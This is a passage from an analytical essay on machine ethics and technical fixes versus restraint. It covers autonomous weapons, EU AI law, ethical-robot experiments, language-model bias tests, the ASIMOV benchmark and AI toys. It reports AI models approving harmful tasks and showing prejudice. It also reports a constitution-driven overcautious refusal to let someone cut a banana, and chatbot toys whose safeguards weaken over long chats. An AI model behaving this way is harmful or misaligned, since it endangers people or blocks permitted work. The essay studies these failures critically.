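Putting off the definition may help diplomats agree on a principle, but they will need one eventually. Wallach imagines a Big Dog, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, carrying explosives to a military outpost, where it will blow up. While it is walking there, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. His second point would require someone to check the target again before the explosion. But commanders also have little or no ability to redirect many cruise missiles after launch, and states will not accept a rule that accidentally bans those missiles. Wallach recognises this and says states will demand a definition that separates the new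 weapons from existing ones.

The last point depends on tests that he thinks armies can't carry out. Fixing an error or adding a feature can change how a complex system behaves and require retesting, and he thinks a machine that keeps learning can't be retested. If he is right, an honest applicant could rarely show that such a weapon was controllable. The plan also leaves out who would hear the application. The military powers might grant exceptions freely if they controlled the decision, but there might never be any if every state had to consent.

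Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance with the ban. The difference between a lethal robot and a nonlethal one can be a few lines of code or a switch, which the owner could remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. Wallach expects states to violate the ban more often than they violate the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He still supports it because it would give other states grounds for condemning violators and would slow an arms race even if it did not stop one.

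### Thierer's objection to slowing down

Wallach would like to slow other technologies as well as weapons. In his book *A Dangerous Master* he argues for controlling potentially harmful technologies while they are still in development. He relies on a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. People cannot predict a technology's social consequences when it is new, and by the time they discover the bad ones, so much of society depends on the technology that it is hard to control.

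Adam Thierer, whose own book argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without permission, thinks this gives governments very little guidance. In a review for the Technology Liberation Front, *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), he complains that Wallach asks when precaution makes sense and when it is an over-reaction, but never supplies a test. He argues that nobody can always tell in advance which inventions to slow or which shared values should decide. Delay also carries risks, since it can hold back things that would improve people's lives. Wallach concedes that precaution can slow beneficial research. Thierer would rather let people learn by trial and error, with product liability and other legal remedies for when things go wrong.

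This is a fair criticism of a general call to slow down. It applies less to the ten-point plan, in which Wallach lists weapons he would ban and specifies who must justify an exception. Thierer's remedies also suit some robots much better than others. A resident injured by the linen robot can sue, and the maker can correct the next model, but a family whose house was destroyed by a foreign army's robot has little chance of suing anyone.

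Thierer allows for precaution where the threatened harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but he admits he has not yet developed these criteria into a full test. Read strictly, his exception would almost never cover a new machine, because nobody knows how likely a machine is to cause such harm until people have used it for a while.

### Machines that act only where people agree

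The Andersons would keep a person in charge wherever people disagree about what is right. Writing with Adam Poulsen and colleagues, they add that the people who design and build a machine should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. That gives designers a reason to keep their machines well within the areas where people agree. Poulsen would also limit machines according to their job. He wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only in situations that designers have defined beforehand. He thinks a surgical robot should make no ethical decisions of its own, since interrupting its main task could injure the patient.

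The Andersons' rule can separate the parts of a system that should act on their own from the parts that should not. Under it, Arkin's governor could stop an attack on a hospital, but a person would have to decide how many civilian deaths were acceptable in destroying a bridge. Someone still has to decide whose agreement counts. If a robot's maker asks only the staff of a care home, it may find a consensus that the robot should report a resident who refuses her pills, even though the residents think it should not.

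Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, look for agreement in the law. They note that about 25 per cent of philosophers base ethics on duties, 23 per cent on consequences and 18 per cent on virtues, so no moral theory is likely to win worldwide support. They would therefore program weapons with the laws of war and with rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. In place of a blanket ban, they propose selective moratoria that stop the development of some autonomous weapons while encouraging others. A permitted weapon would have to meet two conditions:

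- It has moral programming that the parties have agreed on.
- It can judge situations at least as well as a person, for example because its sensors gather data as good as a person's or better.

Arkin accepts that present weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, and so do Umbrello and colleagues. For now, their selective moratoria would cover nearly everything that worries the campaigners. The main difference from a ban is that the moratoria could be lifted once machines meet certain conditions. Umbrello and colleagues go much further than Arkin and conclude that only machines should fight once those conditions are met. They argue partly that an action is free only if reasons precede it, that people seldom act for such reasons, and that a robot's program always supplies them. But a program can cause a robot to fire without giving it a good reason to, and people have to write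 or train the program.

They suggest adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states had already discussed these weapons, and pressuring states that ignore it. They do not name anyone to certify that a weapon meets the conditions. Each state writes its own rules of engagement, so a government could set part of the standard that its own weapons had to meet. They ask states to develop these weapons openly, which would help an outside examiner, but they admit that secrecy has military advantages, and an army is unlikely to show a rival the software that chooses its targets.

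### What the Red Cross would forbid and restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its position on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something matching a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. These weapons need not use AI. A mine fits the definition, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out, and so do some guns that defend ships against missiles.

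The first part of the proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

The second part would restrict all the rest in four ways:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or radars.
- **Extent:** limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale.
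- **Situation:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to oversee the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

ICRC (2026) keeps this structure and adds that a weapon should, where necessary, be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Armed forces already observe many of these limits. According to the 2025 paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Much of the second part would therefore make current good practice compulsory, which is easier to ask of an army than giving up a weapon it relies on. Armies used mines much more freely, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict or ban mines. The ICRC fears that swarms and more offensive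 weapons will weaken the current limits on autonomous weapons.

The ban on targeting people would apply even to a robot that met Arkin's standard, so nobody would have to certify that a robot had met it. Arkin could fairly object that some civilians might die because an army used soldiers instead of robots. The ban also depends on what the weapon is designed to target. An autonomous missile that seeks tanks would apparently remain lawful under the right restrictions, even though it kills the crew.

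The ban on unpredictable weapons would require someone to judge which weapons are unpredictable. The proposals had significant support among many states by 2022, according to Council of Delegates (2022), but those states may not agree on what "unpredictable" means. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate over the word's meaning. Predictability also depends on where a military uses the weapon, since the risk of hitting the wrong target can grow with the complexity of the surroundings. A gun that behaves predictably on the open sea may not do so in a harbour full of fishing boats, so certifying it once, at the factory, would not be enough.

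### Bans and duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar combination into law, though it does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes. Article 5 forbids some practices outright, and Chapter III imposes technical duties on systems classed as high-risk. According to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, the makers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, provide for human oversight and have the systems assessed.

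Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and one of the new bans depends on technical safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Good filters may therefore make an otherwise illegal image generator legal. The company must judge its filters before launch, and an authority may later disagree.

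The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for assessing systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission had wanted to tie the delay to readiness, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. As a result, nobody can prolong the delay just because the standards are late, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready.

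Under Arkin's moratorium, robots would stay out of service until somebody showed that they met the standard. In Europe, an unfinished standard delays the duties instead, and companies can go on selling the systems under whatever other laws apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, however, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed this problem without fixing it.

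Robots also come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. Manufacturers must meet its essential health and safety requirements, including new ones for autonomous machines and for people and machines working together. EUbusiness reports that six categories of machinery need third-party certification. The proposals for weapons include no equivalent outside certifier. Under Article 25, makers of a second listed group of machines may assess their own products only if they build them to official standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a third party must assess the machines.

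The 2026 amendment took machinery, including its AI safety components, out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping laws. European trade unions object in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Machinery Regulation does not yet contain equivalent duties for AI, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI should brake before a collision but does not recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

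EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until the Commission acts. The unions reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Their worry is reasonable, although general machinery safety law still covers the forklift.

The maker also has some say over whether the strictest duties apply. Under the amended AI Act, software has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not count. If the Machinery Regulation adopts the same test, the maker of the linen robot could describe the program that steers it around residents as a way to deliver meals faster. That description should not be enough to avoid the strictest duties, because Mondaq's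 *EU AI Act* explains that such features escape the high-risk class only if their failure would not endanger anyone. But the maker would be the first to judge whether a failure could hurt a resident, and would have to do so before the robot is used around residents.

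## Do ethical controls in robots work?

Under most of these proposals, a robot could enter service once someone has shown that its safeguards work. Researchers have been trying to show this for more than a decade, at first with small laboratory robots that rescued one another and now mostly by asking large AI models what a robot should do.

### Rescuing a robot from a hole

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small robot, named A after Asimov, the ability to predict what would happen to itself and to another robot, and to risk its own safety to protect the other. A second small robot, H, stood in for a human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole it was heading for. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across, and the researchers gave A its location.

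Every half second, a simulator tested about 30 actions that A could take, simulated the next ten seconds for each, and estimated the danger to each robot. Winfield and colleagues explain the choice with an example in which danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, it scores 0, but the person falls into the hole and scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they both score 4, because they may collide at low speed. When the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here means risking the collision.

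In the laboratory, A kept H out of the hole without having to hit H. A drove close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which made H swerve away, and then went on to its own destination. Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), reports that A rescued H every time but does not give the number of runs.

The researchers then added another stand-in for a person, so that two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but it would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn round, and reach neither in time.

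The design of the simulator probably explains this. It started afresh every half second, with no memory of A's last decision. This helped when one robot was in danger, because each new prediction corrected the errors in the last one. But when two were in equal danger, nothing in the program favoured either, so A could keep changing course. A's successes depended a lot on luck. The robots never started from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other and had already set off.

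Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save, because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. But sticking to a decision is a separate problem from making it. A robot that chose at random and stuck to its choice would probably have saved someone in nearly every run, without its programmers having to say whose life mattered more.

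This experiment did measure an outcome, namely whether H reached the hole. But the conditions made A's task much easier. Overhead cameras tracked all the robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and A could not have responded to a change in its surroundings. H travelled in a nearly straight line and swerved when A came close. A care-home resident walking towards a wet floor might stop, turn back or push the robot aside. A fence around the hole would also have kept both robots out of it in all 33 runs.

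### How easily a helpful robot becomes a harmful one

Four years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, examined how hard it would be to misuse such a robot. They used two humanoid robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Their version had two buttons instead of cups, one of which was the winning choice. One robot played the person, who had to guess, and the other was an assistant that knew the answer.

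The assistant watched which button the player was approaching. It then predicted what would happen if it did nothing, walked to either button or pointed at either one. If the player was heading for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms towards the correct one, and the player changed direction. If the player had guessed correctly, the assistant did nothing.

The researchers then made small changes to how the assistant valued the outcomes it predicted. One change made it compete with the player by going to the winning button itself. Another made it point the player towards the losing button, although it gained nothing by doing so. Vanderelst and Winfield call this "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same ability to predict what will happen to people whether it helps or harms them. They show three repetitions of each case, which are enough to demonstrate that the change works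 but too few to establish how reliably.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that a manufacturer, a user or an intruder might corrupt a robot's ethics, and that this risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots on which people's safety depends. In a 2018 Robohub article, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer so sure.

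The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a few rules control what they do. But they did not compare attacks on robots with and without such rules, and they already had access to the code they changed. A driverless car with no ethics program must still detect pedestrians to avoid them, and someone who took control of the car could use that ability too.

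They also consider a robot that checks its ethical rules with a secure server and, if the check fails, keeps running without them. This makes sense only if the robot is safe enough without those rules, so its maker would still need the bumpers, speed limits and restrictions on use that critics of machine ethics recommend.

A mistake could do as much damage as an attack. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) warns that a typing error could completely reverse the priorities of a related robot by Vanderelst and Winfield. The robot could then act to harm people, whereas a lift door with a failed sensor endangers only those in its way.

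### Colin Allen on the progress of the field

By 2020 researchers had published many designs for ethical machines but had no agreed way to test them. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases and found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. They included systems described in enough detail to build, so not all 48 were necessarily running.

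Nallur reports that researchers in the field tended to test their programs on dilemmas, and counted a program as a success if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. Such a test can show that a program does what its designer intended, but not that it would do any good on a hospital ward. Susan and Michael Anderson and their colleagues, for example, built a program to advise nurses on matters such as whether to try again when a patient refuses an antibiotic. According to Nallur, nobody ever tested it with users in a real setting.

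More than ten years after *Moral Machines*, Colin Allen and his co-author, Wendell Wallach, discussed the field's progress on a Carnegie Council podcast. Wallach said that nobody had made a serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgements until Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (unrelated to Colin Allen). Users typed in a situation, and Delphi labelled it, for example, as acceptable or wrong. Its makers had trained it partly on people's judgements of such situations.

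Allen was not impressed by Delphi. It answered that mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children was wrong, but that genocide was acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. Users quickly got it to produce racist and sexist answers, and its makers added a notice that it was only an experiment. Allen got it to answer that releasing a system like Delphi was unacceptable.

He thinks its makers were wrong to rely entirely on examples. They had rejected explicit principles because philosophers had argued about them for centuries without settling anything. Allen had been saying since 2000 that a moral machine would need both principles and examples.

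He had also begun a project on the people who design, sell and use AI. He wants them to have what he calls wisdom, meaning that they understand the limits of their own knowledge. Pilots have to train before they fly a complicated aircraft, and he asks why people who buy self-driving cars shouldn't practise in a simulator that shows them where the software is likely to fail. He suspects that neither carmakers nor their customers want this. This focus on people differs greatly from his 2006 claim that machines must recognise harmful consequences for themselves, although he has not given up on machines that do.

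### Testing language models for prejudice and unlawful acts

Engineers now use language models to plan what robots do, and researchers have tested those models mainly by giving them questions to answer. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and two colleagues wrote 16 prompts based on jobs that roboticists have proposed for robots. In one, the robot must say whether it will stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away. The researchers changed the description of the person, for example from "a German person" to "a blind person", and recorded how likely the model was to give each answer.

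They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B. Some of the results were ugly:

- As a security robot, Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high risk, with a probability of at least 70 per cent.
- As a factory robot, GPT-3.5 had little trust in people described as "mute" or "gypsy".
- GPT-3.5 expected a "gypsy" person's office to be dirty, but not a "Romani" person's, though both words refer to the same group.
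- When GPT-3.5 needed somebody to cook dinner, it almost always preferred a non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability was.

When acting as rescue robots, both models tended to give low priority to groups such as white and able-bodied people. The researchers consider this mostly a good result, because disasters do more harm to people whom society already excludes. That is true of whole populations, but a robot that finds two people under the rubble should look at how badly each is hurt.

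The prompts forced the models to choose, so a model could not answer that a person's religion does not indicate whether they are dangerous. A well-designed robot should be able to give that answer. Both models are also old now. These results are a good reason to test whatever model a robot uses today, but they are not evidence of how that model would answer.

The researchers then gave models 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee, and asked whether each was acceptable and how feasible it was. All the models failed. Some, for instance, approved of taking away a person's mobility aid.

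A model fails if it rates even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or even one impossible task as feasible, such as sorting visitors into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. Azeem and colleagues compare this standard to the one for aircraft, where one failed part in a small sample is enough to stop the first test flights.

The standard makes sense for deciding whether to put a general-purpose robot on sale. It is less useful for measuring progress, since a model that accepts one harmful task gets the same verdict as a model that accepts them all. A model can also fail for correctly answering that a robot with an arm could take away somebody's walking stick, even though it has not agreed to do it. The standard counts a model that refuses harmless tasks as safe, although a robot that refuses to fetch a resident's inhaler is unsafe.

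These tests measured how well models answered written questions, and no robot moved in any of them. Better answers might also mean that fewer people get hurt, but only if a robot acts on those answers and its other parts work.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark

Along with their robot constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise ordinary physical dangers, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model must classify the instruction as undesirable or not, and scores a point when its answer matches that of the people who answered the same question. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

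Some of the questions start from real injuries. About 100 American hospitals report emergency cases to a national database, and Sermanet and colleagues had a language model turn cases from 2023 into short scenes. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline forgets to use the guard. In another, a school caretaker mops a hallway and leaves without putting out a warning sign. Because some types of injury are more common than others, the researchers reweighted the scenes to cover more varied situations.

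The most-quoted result is that a model with the best constitution agreed with people 84.3 per cent of the time. That figure is an average of two very different conditions. In the normal condition, the model simply answers the questions. In the adversary condition, the researchers instruct it to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution if it has one. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

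| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules, before amendment | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution therefore adds only about four points when nobody has interfered with the model. Even this comparison slightly favours the constitution, because the model without one was given a vaguer question. The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, but the three-word constitution "Do no harm" reached 86.3 per cent in the normal condition. The unamended list of 32 rules did worse than no rules.

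A model that has learned from examples and also follows written principles is close to the combination that Allen recommended. On this evidence, most of its good judgement comes from what it has already learned, and the written rules matter most when something has corrupted that judgement. This protection is still useful because some people will try to get around a robot's safeguards. A test in which everybody cooperates therefore makes the safeguards look better than they are.

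On the questions about injuries, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time without a constitution. The best result with a constitution was 94.7 per cent. The full collection contains nearly three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them, and only 163 of those concern injuries. If each label counted equally, the improvement from 90 to 95 per cent would be a difference of about eight answers.

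This benchmark measures how well a model answers questions about written or pictured scenes, not how many people a robot would hurt. The hospital records describe injuries people cause themselves or each other in everyday life, and a robot may cause quite different ones. The benchmark also deducts no more for overlooking a fatal danger than for overlooking a cut finger. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer many of the picture questions without looking at the picture, and they added 159 instructions that it can judge only by looking.

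In a test on live video, some of a model's mistakes were far too cautious. It refused to let a person cut up a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. A linen robot that followed this rule could not open a door on its own, so it would not hurt anyone in the next room, but it also could not do its job.

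Work from 2026 is somewhat closer to real use. Weiner and Korpan tested models on real encounters between people and robots, but only for how well the models understood those encounters. Google DeepMind says its latest reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when somebody comes near. That is better evidence than a written answer, because halting is something the robot does. But a developer's description of its own robot cannot show how often the robot would fail to halt in a crowded corridor.

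### Evidence that would settle the question

The cheapest useful experiment would check whether scores like these predict what robots do. Researchers could test several models with different scores in the same robot, working in a staged kitchen with crash-test dummies, hot pans and wet floors. If the models with higher scores caused fewer dangerous incidents, a company could reasonably use the benchmark to choose between them, but otherwise a better score would be no reason to trust a robot around people.

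Showing that an ethics program prevents injuries would take a trial in real buildings. Some care homes would use robots that deliver linen with the program installed, and others would use the same robots with only bumpers, a low speed limit and restricted hours. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the program adds anything to those simpler measures. The researchers should also count missed deliveries and the times when staff switched the program off, because the program could reduce injuries just by keeping the robots from doing their work.

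Such a trial would have to be large. If ordinary robots injured somebody once in every 10,000 hours and the program halved this rate, each group would need about 450,000 hours of work to give a good chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 150 robots working eight hours a day for a year, which helps explain why researchers prefer written questions. They could make the trial smaller by counting near misses, but only after checking that robots with fewer near misses also cause fewer injuries. Driverless cars are easier to study because they cover enough miles for researchers to compare their crash records with those of human drivers.

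Ronald Arkin's prediction that armed robots will one day behave more ethically than soldiers is still untested. His demonstrations took place in a simulator and did not compare the robots with soldiers facing the same decisions. Nallur adds that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate.

Nobody could run a fair trial of his claim in a war, but an army could test part of it without using weapons. Soldiers and the robot's software would see the same scenes through the same sensors, including people who are surrendering, wounded fighters and children with toy guns. Outside examiners would choose the scenes and keep them secret until the test. They would also decide beforehand which soldiers to compare the robot with, and how to weigh a civilian shot by mistake against an attacker who gets away. The army could then publish how many mistakes the soldiers and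 the software made without showing a rival how the software chooses targets.

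## Does work on technical fixes delay restraint?

Even if linen robots with the ethics program injured fewer residents in such a trial, some critics would still object. They expect a successful program to make people less willing to limit or stop the robots, an effect known as crowding out.

A drop in support for restraint would not prove that technical work does harm. If the program prevents most of the injuries, a care home has less reason to keep its robot out of the corridors by day, and relaxing the rule may be sensible. Technical work does harm when it reduces support for restraint more than it reduces the danger, or when it leads people to stop pressing for something the program can't provide, such as more nurses.

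### Three ways a fix could crowd out restraint

Money and attention are limited, so work on technical fixes could delay restraint without changing anyone's opinion. A charity that pays a laboratory to make care robots more ethical may have less to give to residents who want the robots gone, and a committee with one afternoon for the subject may spend it discussing sensors. If this is happening, spending on inspections, campaigns and extra staff should fall as spending on the fix rises, and agendas should show a similar shift. There should be no such effect if the money comes from a robot maker that would never have paid for nurses.

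A fix can also make a product look legitimate. Families who would have refused an ordinary robot may accept one with an ethics program. If the word "ethics" itself reassures them, they would probably accept the robot even if the program prevented no harm. They would probably also prefer a robot with an ethics program to one with a speed limit that prevented just as many injuries.

Finally, a promised fix can postpone a decision. For example, a council about to restrict the robots might put off the vote after hearing that better software will arrive next year. If promises have this effect, we would expect proposals to stall while a fix is pending, and officials to give the fix as their reason. Support for restraint would probably return if the software arrived late or failed, unless the maker promised another fix.

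### The Taser drone

In June 2022, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a Texas school, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a drone to stop mass shootings. A remote operator would use its stun gun to incapacitate an attacker in less than 60 seconds. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said that after these events people "get stuck in fruitless debates". He also offered "Three Laws of First Responder Robotics" as groundwork for an ethical and legal framework. The drone is very close to Alvin Weinberg's idea of a technological fix, because it wouldn't have required anyone to change their mind about guns.

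Axon's ethics board had worked on a Taser drone for more than a year but, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), had never considered using one against mass shootings. Its chair, Barry Friedman, begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that many members thought the company was "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. Nine of the 13 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* quotes the resigning members' view that the plan had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem". They also expected the drone's surveillance to harm communities of colour.

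Smith was offering a machine as a way past the political argument over guns, but there is no sign that it worked. The plan was public for less than a week before Axon paused it, and Congress passed a modest gun law later that month. Years of work on safeguards had not made the board members reluctant to say no, either. They had earlier persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras. However, their advice may have made Axon look more responsible while they stayed, and resigning was a protest they could make only once.

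Axon remained interested in drones after the pause, and The Markup reports that it later bought a maker of military drones. In November 2026 Axon announced it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, whose drones fly to emergencies ahead of police officers. More than 28 million Americans now live within two miles of a dock for these drones. Axon did not mention arming them in that announcement. In a separate announcement that month about police drones in Maryland, it promised that decisions would stay "in human hands" and pointed to its new ethics council. The resignations stopped a weapon, but aerial police surveillance, which had also worried the board, has become much more common.

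### A teddy bear and a moratorium

The AI toy bear Kumma is a better test case, because its maker did repair it. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of chatbot toys by a consumer group, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and talked at length about sexual practices. OpenAI, whose model the bear used by default, suspended the manufacturer, FoloToy, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear.

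Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* that FoloToy began selling Kumma again after a week of safety review. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, thought a week seemed short but said the real question was whether the toy performed better. Kumma had improved by December, when PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

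FoloToy quoted PIRG's phrase "better behaved" as "meaningful external validation", and said it did not believe in waiting for regulation to catch up. The company was using a fix to make its product look legitimate. The bear had done better on particular questions, but PIRG still warned that such safeguards vary in effectiveness. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that advises families about technology, tested three other toys and found that they create emotional attachment by design, which better filters would not change. It advised against AI toys for children aged five and under.

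California adopted a moratorium on toys with chatbots despite the favourable retest. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the four-year moratorium in January 2026, weeks after the retest. Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026) describes a bill that covered toys for children under 12, but the final version covers toys for children under 16. It passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031.

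The new law bans toys that contain a "companion chatbot", meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety*, a maker has to remove the features that make the toy a companion, and adding content filters, parental controls or limits on playing time is not enough. Kumma would therefore be illegal as long as it remained a companion, even if it behaved perfectly. PIRG's tests had led to improvements in the bear, but its California branch still supported the bill.

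Padilla's stated purpose for the ban, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), was to allow time "to modernize guardrails". On his account, restraint gives the state time to find a fix. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that the ban only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will have to decide how to regulate the toys when it expires. That is a fair point, since the ban ends on a fixed date even if no one has written better rules.

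California's actions a year earlier offer some evidence of postponement. A 2025 law, also by Padilla, relied on safeguards. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Austin, 2026) reports that Newsom approved a chatbot disclosure law in 2025 but vetoed a stricter limit on children's access. Perhaps the safeguards made the veto easier. If so, the delay for toys was only about a year. But the state still relies mainly on technical fixes for chatbots on phones and tablets, so a child who can't have a talking toy may still be able to talk to similar software on a screen. The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that another law from the same package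 requires parental controls and risk assessments for chatbots.

PIRG's tests in November 2026 suggest why one company's repair did not satisfy anyone for long. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma had improved, as had a robot called Miko 3. Yet a PIRG associate told CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* that all seven toys the group tested, including Kumma, gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects. Two other toys became sexually explicit, a panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which had also failed the year before. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Cross says the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. A parent who tried either toy in a shop would probably not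 have noticed the problem. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their online listings for the toys PIRG had flagged.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy was also a form of restraint, but it is unclear how well it worked. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's newer models, while OpenAI said the company was still cut off. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers on three companies' platforms and built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on each, in less than 15 minutes each time.

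### Face recognition got better and then left the market

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum worried that correcting bias in face recognition would make it easier to sell. The history of the best-known audits is a good test of that fear. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from three companies, including IBM and Microsoft, classified faces as male or female in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1 per cent for all three companies, but the highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 per cent.

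All three companies released better versions within months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31 per cent of those women.

Three companies restricted their face recognition businesses in June 2020, although two of them had already fixed much of the problem that the auditors measured. This suggests that better accuracy had not removed the pressure for restraint. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon halted police use of its software for a year, and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was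 a national law to govern it.

The protests were the immediate cause of the companies' decisions, so the audits don't fully explain them. But the audits had given campaigners figures that anyone could understand, which were useful both to people who wanted better software and to people who wanted none. The police could still buy from other suppliers, which limited what the companies' decisions achieved.

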